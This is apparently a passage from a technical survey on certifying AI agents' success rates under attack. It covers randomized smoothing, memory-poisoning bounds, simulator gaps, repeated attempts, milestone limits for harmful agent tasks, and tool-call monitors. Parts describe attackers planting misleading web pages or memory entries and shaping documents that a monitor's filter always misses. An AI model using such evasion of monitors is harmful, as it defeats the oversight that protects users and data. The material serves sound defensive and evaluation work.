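For images, random noise can provide this link. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a stronger guarantee than earlier researchers had, and later work builds on it. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and label the result with an ordinary classifier. The *smoothed classifier* gives an image the label that the ordinary classifier would most often give to noisy copies of that image.

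Let p be the probability of that label. Suppose an attacker changes the image by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The probability of the same label is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smoothed label can't change while this probability is above one half. If p itself is above one half, the label is therefore safe against every change smaller than

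R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The noisy copies of the original image form a cloud of points, and those of the altered image form a second cloud of the same shape with its centre a distance r away. The ordinary classifier gives a different label to a share 1 − p of the first cloud. In the worst case, all of these points lie where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. For two Gaussian clouds, that region is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the line between the centres. The boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the first centre and r/σ standard deviations closer to the second, which gives the formula. The argument uses only p, so it works for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone isn't enough to guarantee a larger radius.

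Since p is unknown, the procedure replaces it with a Clopper-Pearson lower bound. It estimates the most common label from 100 noisy copies of the input, then counts how often that label occurs in 100,000 new ones. The samples must be separate for the same reason as when choosing the best of several agents. If the bound is no higher than one half, the procedure gives no certificate.

Certifying a large radius takes many samples, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. In that case, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is 1.50σ with 100 samples, 2.46σ with 1,000, 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples.

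On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full range of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Accuracy without an attack was 67% at the lowest noise level in these results and 44% at the highest. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not apply if a company deploys the ordinary one instead.

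### Smoothing for agents that act in several steps

An attacker can watch what an agent does and adjust. What the attacker changes next then depends on earlier noise, so the noisy observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution, and the proof for a single image does not apply.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the guarantee to this case. Their agents receive numerical observations, such as the pixels of a video game, and add new Gaussian noise to each one before acting. The attacker can alter every observation, using everything that has happened so far, within a total budget B. The budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes over the whole run. If the agent succeeds with probability p under noise alone, then under any such attack

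P(success) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

The formula is the same as for a single image. Kumar and colleagues first show that a randomized attacker has no advantage over one that follows a fixed rule. They then show that adapting is no better than using the whole budget on the first observation, in the worst case for an unknown agent and environment.

A test of the noisy agent can therefore give a bound for every attacker within the budget. The table uses 95% confidence and assumes that every trial succeeds.

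| Trials without a failure | No attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.455 |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.924 |

Extra trials matter more under a threat model than in an ordinary test. They raise the bound by only 0.03 when there is no attack, but double it for the largest attack budget.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method with 10,000 runs on each of four simple tasks. In two of them, balancing a pole on a cart and playing one round of Pong, the guaranteed average reward under any attack was higher than what undefended agents achieved under an actual attack. But the certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong. An attacker who can change every observation by a set amount needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a fixed budget covers less of what that attacker can do as the game gets longer.

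*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) also bounds an agent's average reward from repeated noisy runs, and aims to extend the certified radius.

### Why text and tools have no ready distance

A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but language models read tokens from a fixed list, so adding Gaussian noise to a token has no meaning, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains. The number of changed words gives a distance between two texts, but it is a poor measure of harm, because adding "not" can reverse an instruction while a complete rewording may leave its meaning intact.

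Current methods therefore certify against narrower kinds of change. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words in a sentence, fills the gaps with similar words to create many versions, and then uses the most common label. This suits an attacker who can alter only a few words of a sentence. An attacker who writes a whole web page or tool description isn't limited this way, so Yeon and colleagues certify over a specified distribution of tools instead of a distance.

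*SMSR* (2026) deals with agents that share a memory across sessions, so a malicious entry stored in one session can reach a different user in a later one. The method assumes that the attacker controls a limited number of the entries the agent might retrieve, and it adapts an argument based on hiding random parts of the input.

A simplified case shows how such an argument works. Suppose an agent has 20 candidate entries and reads three of them at random. If an attacker has replaced two, the agent misses both with probability

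(18 × 17 × 16) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.716

When the agent misses the two replaced entries, it behaves exactly as it would without the attack. The attack can therefore reduce the success rate by at most 0.284, whatever the two entries contain. A lower bound of 0.970 from trials with clean memory falls to 0.686 under this attack, and to 0.075 if ten entries are replaced. The guarantee depends on how many entries an outsider can write, which software can limit. It doesn't require measuring how much the text has changed.

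### When deployment differs from the test

An attack can make the inputs in deployment differ from those in the test, and so can harder tasks from users or a change to a website's layout. Let P be the distribution of inputs in the test and Q the distribution in deployment. If the agent's success probability on each input stays the same, two standard inequalities limit how much the change from P to Q can affect its overall success rate.

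The first uses the *total variation distance* TV(P, Q), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. The success rate can't fall by more than this distance:

p(Q) ≥ p(P) − TV(P, Q)

The second uses the largest *likelihood ratio* M, which is how many times more likely any input is in deployment than in the test. Since Q(x) is never more than M times P(x), the failure rate can grow at most M-fold:

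1 − p(Q) ≤ M · (1 − p(P))

The table applies both to a certified success rate of 0.99. The first row assumes that tasks within the hard and easy groups stay the same.

| Change in deployment | Distance | Largest ratio | Bound from distance | Bound from ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks rise from 10% to 30% | 0.20 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 2% of tasks are of a kind absent from the test | 0.02 | unlimited | 0.97 | 0 |
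| An attacker always sends the same one of 1,000 inputs | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio gives a better bound than the distance when the mix of familiar tasks changes, but a worse one when a few tasks are new. Neither helps against the attacker in the last row.

Testers can't estimate either quantity from the trials, because every trial comes from P. More trials would make the estimated success rate in the test more precise but give no information about Q. Testers can use records of actual use to estimate how the share of hard tasks has changed, and can account for the uncertainty in that estimate by giving it part of α. But the hard tasks may also have changed in ways that nobody recorded, and past use can't show what an attacker will do next. Smoothing avoids this problem because the testers choose the noise and know exactly how a permitted change would shift its distribution.

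### From the simulator to the world

When trials take place in a simulator, P describes the simulated world and Q the real one. Small differences can build up over a long run. Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened so far, the distance between the simulator's possible responses and the real ones is at most ε. It is then possible to pair simulated and real runs so that they stay identical at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. After T steps they are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, which gives

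real success rate ≥ L − (1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)

where L is a lower bound on the success rate in the simulator. With L = 0.99 and 100 steps, an ε of 0.001 leaves a bound of 0.895, and an ε of 0.01 leaves only 0.356. These figures allow for the worst case, in which every difference makes the agent fail. Many differences are harmless, but trials in the simulator can't show which ones. The ice-pouring robot tested by Vincent and colleagues mostly failed when another red object was in view, and the designer of a simulator could easily leave such an object out.

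A smaller test in the real world avoids the need to estimate ε. If the agent succeeds in 59 out of 59 real trials, the testers can certify a success rate of at least 0.95 for those conditions without any assumption about the simulator. The simulator is still useful for finding failures and choosing the version to test.

If testers can show that the simulator is never easier than reality, the lower bound also holds in the real world, even if they don't know how much the two differ. Most simulators, however, are easier in some ways and harder in others.

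The agent or an attacker may also act differently once testing ends. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, makes the general point that the certificate does not cover behaviour that changes after the assessment.

### Repeated attempts

An agent with a success rate of 0.99 per attempt has a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366, of succeeding on all of 100 independent attempts. For a 95% chance of succeeding on all 100, it needs a success rate of about 0.9995 per attempt. Certifying that rate takes 5,841 trials without a failure.

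Differences between tasks can raise the expected share of users who see only successes, but can't lower it. If each user repeats a single task 100 times, and the average success rate over users is 0.99, then on average at least 36.6% of users will see all 100 attempts succeed.

An attacker who learns from each attempt makes failure more likely. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on all of 100 random inputs (0.999¹⁰⁰), but an attacker who never repeats an input is certain to find the one that causes failure within 1,000 attempts. Raising the single-attempt success rate to the power of 100 doesn't account for this learning.

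Testers can include the attacker's learning by treating a whole series of attempts as one trial. The simulated attacker keeps its memory through the 100 attempts in a series and starts afresh for the next, and a trial scores 1 only if the agent never fails. If the agent gets through 59 series without a failure, the test certifies at least a 95% chance of surviving a series against that attacker. This takes 5,900 runs, about the same as the 5,841 needed when each attempt is a separate trial.

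### What a failed attempt erases

When the agent itself is the danger, the question is how many attempts it needs to complete a harmful task. In the calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, the answer depends heavily on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. Their data come from the 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed ten times at each of four milestones. The limit for a 1% risk, at 97.5% confidence, was 169 attempts if a failure erases all progress and 10 if it erases none.

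If the agent passes each milestone with the same probability p per attempt, the probability that it fails all 40 attempts is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This is 2.5% when p is 0.088, so 40 failures rule out a higher common rate at 97.5% confidence.

If every failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. Within B attempts, such a run can end at any of B − 3 places, so

P(completion) ≤ (B − 3) · p⁴

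With p = 0.088, this stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A computer search that also covered unequal milestone rates raised the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes among B attempts are enough. At the same value of p, the binomial formula gives a risk of 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven.

Either rule could apply to the same attack on a computer network. If the defenders detect a failed move and remove the intruder, the agent has to start again. If they don't, the agent keeps the passwords it has already found. A certificate for such a task has to state which situation it assumes.

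The difference also affects how much testing is necessary. When the permitted risk is small, the number of failures testers must record grows roughly with the fourth root of B if the agent loses all its progress, with the square root if it keeps a checkpoint after the second milestone, and in proportion to B if it keeps everything. For a million attempts and a permitted risk of one in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that testers need about 1,200 failures if the agent loses all its progress and 16 million if it keeps everything.

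These limits rest on the untested assumption that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test, whatever it has learned or stored by then. It is not enough for this to hold on average, because the outcomes of attempts in the same campaign can share a cause. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns the agent finds an approach that passes every milestone, and in the rest it passes none. If every test attempt starts a new campaign, each milestone has a success rate of 0.088, as in the calculation. But the agent has an 8.8% chance of completing the task in its first four attempts, compared with 0.006% if the attempts were independent.

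### Building a system bound from its parts

Testers may also want to combine bounds for separate components into a bound for the whole system. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this for a *monitor*, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. The monitor enforces a policy, such as one against sending confidential data to outsiders. Its checks rely on imperfect tools, such as one that removes personal details from a document. Testers run each tool on examples with known answers and compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate. The monitor tracks data through the agent's actions, combines these bounds into an upper limit on the probability of breaking the policy, and blocks the call if this limit is too high.

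The method doesn't assume that failures are independent. In one example, a classifier gives two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing secret information. A monitor that compares each message separately with a threshold of 0.50 would let both through. The probability that at least one contains a secret is 0.59 if the two are independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70, so a conservative monitor has to use 0.70.

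Independence matters even more when one tool is a backup for another. If two filters each miss 1% of secrets, a secret gets past both in 0.01% of cases if their failures are independent, but in 1% of cases if they miss the same secrets. Finding the exact worst case takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that can overstate the risk but never understate it.

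Their guarantee assumes that tool failures are independent of the attacker's actions. They suggest justifying this either by giving the tools only input that an attacker can't influence or by using tools that resist the relevant attacks, but they leave others to check the assumption. It is a strong assumption because the attacker in their threat model knows the tools and their failure rates. If a filter misses 1% of ordinary documents, an attacker who controls a document's format can choose one that the filter always misses. The 1% measured in tests is then an average over the wrong distribution, and every system bound that uses it may be wrong.

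### Wording a certificate

A certificate should let a reader see which inputs, attackers and conditions it covers. Here is a model for an imaginary agent that books travel:

> With 95% confidence, the agent's success rate is at least 0.897 under the test conditions described here. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound for 95 successes in 100 independent trials, with the number of trials fixed in advance. The agent used the model revision, prompt, tools and settings listed in the test plan. Each trial ran in version 3 of the simulator with a new booking request drawn at random from the stated source. In each trial, the stated generator produced one misleading web page. It had access to the request but kept nothing from earlier trials. A trial counted as a success if the agent made the correct booking within 50 steps and within the user's spending limit. Crashes counted as failures,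 and a person checked all 95 successes.

The certificate does not support any of these claims:

- "There is a 95% probability that this agent's success rate is above 0.897." That would require a prior.
- "The agent handles every kind of booking at least 89.7% of the time." The bound is an average over requests, and the agent may always fail on some of them.
- "No misleading web page can push the success rate below 0.897." A different generator, or a person who reuses the page that worked best, may do more damage.
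- "The agent will complete ten bookings in a row 89.7% of the time." At a success rate of 0.897, ten independent bookings all succeed only 34% of the time.
- "The agent will do as well on live websites." All the trials took place in the simulator.
- "The next version will be at least as good." The trials tested only the listed version.
- "This agent is better than one with a bound of 0.741." The other agent may have succeeded in ten trials out of ten and simply had a shorter test.
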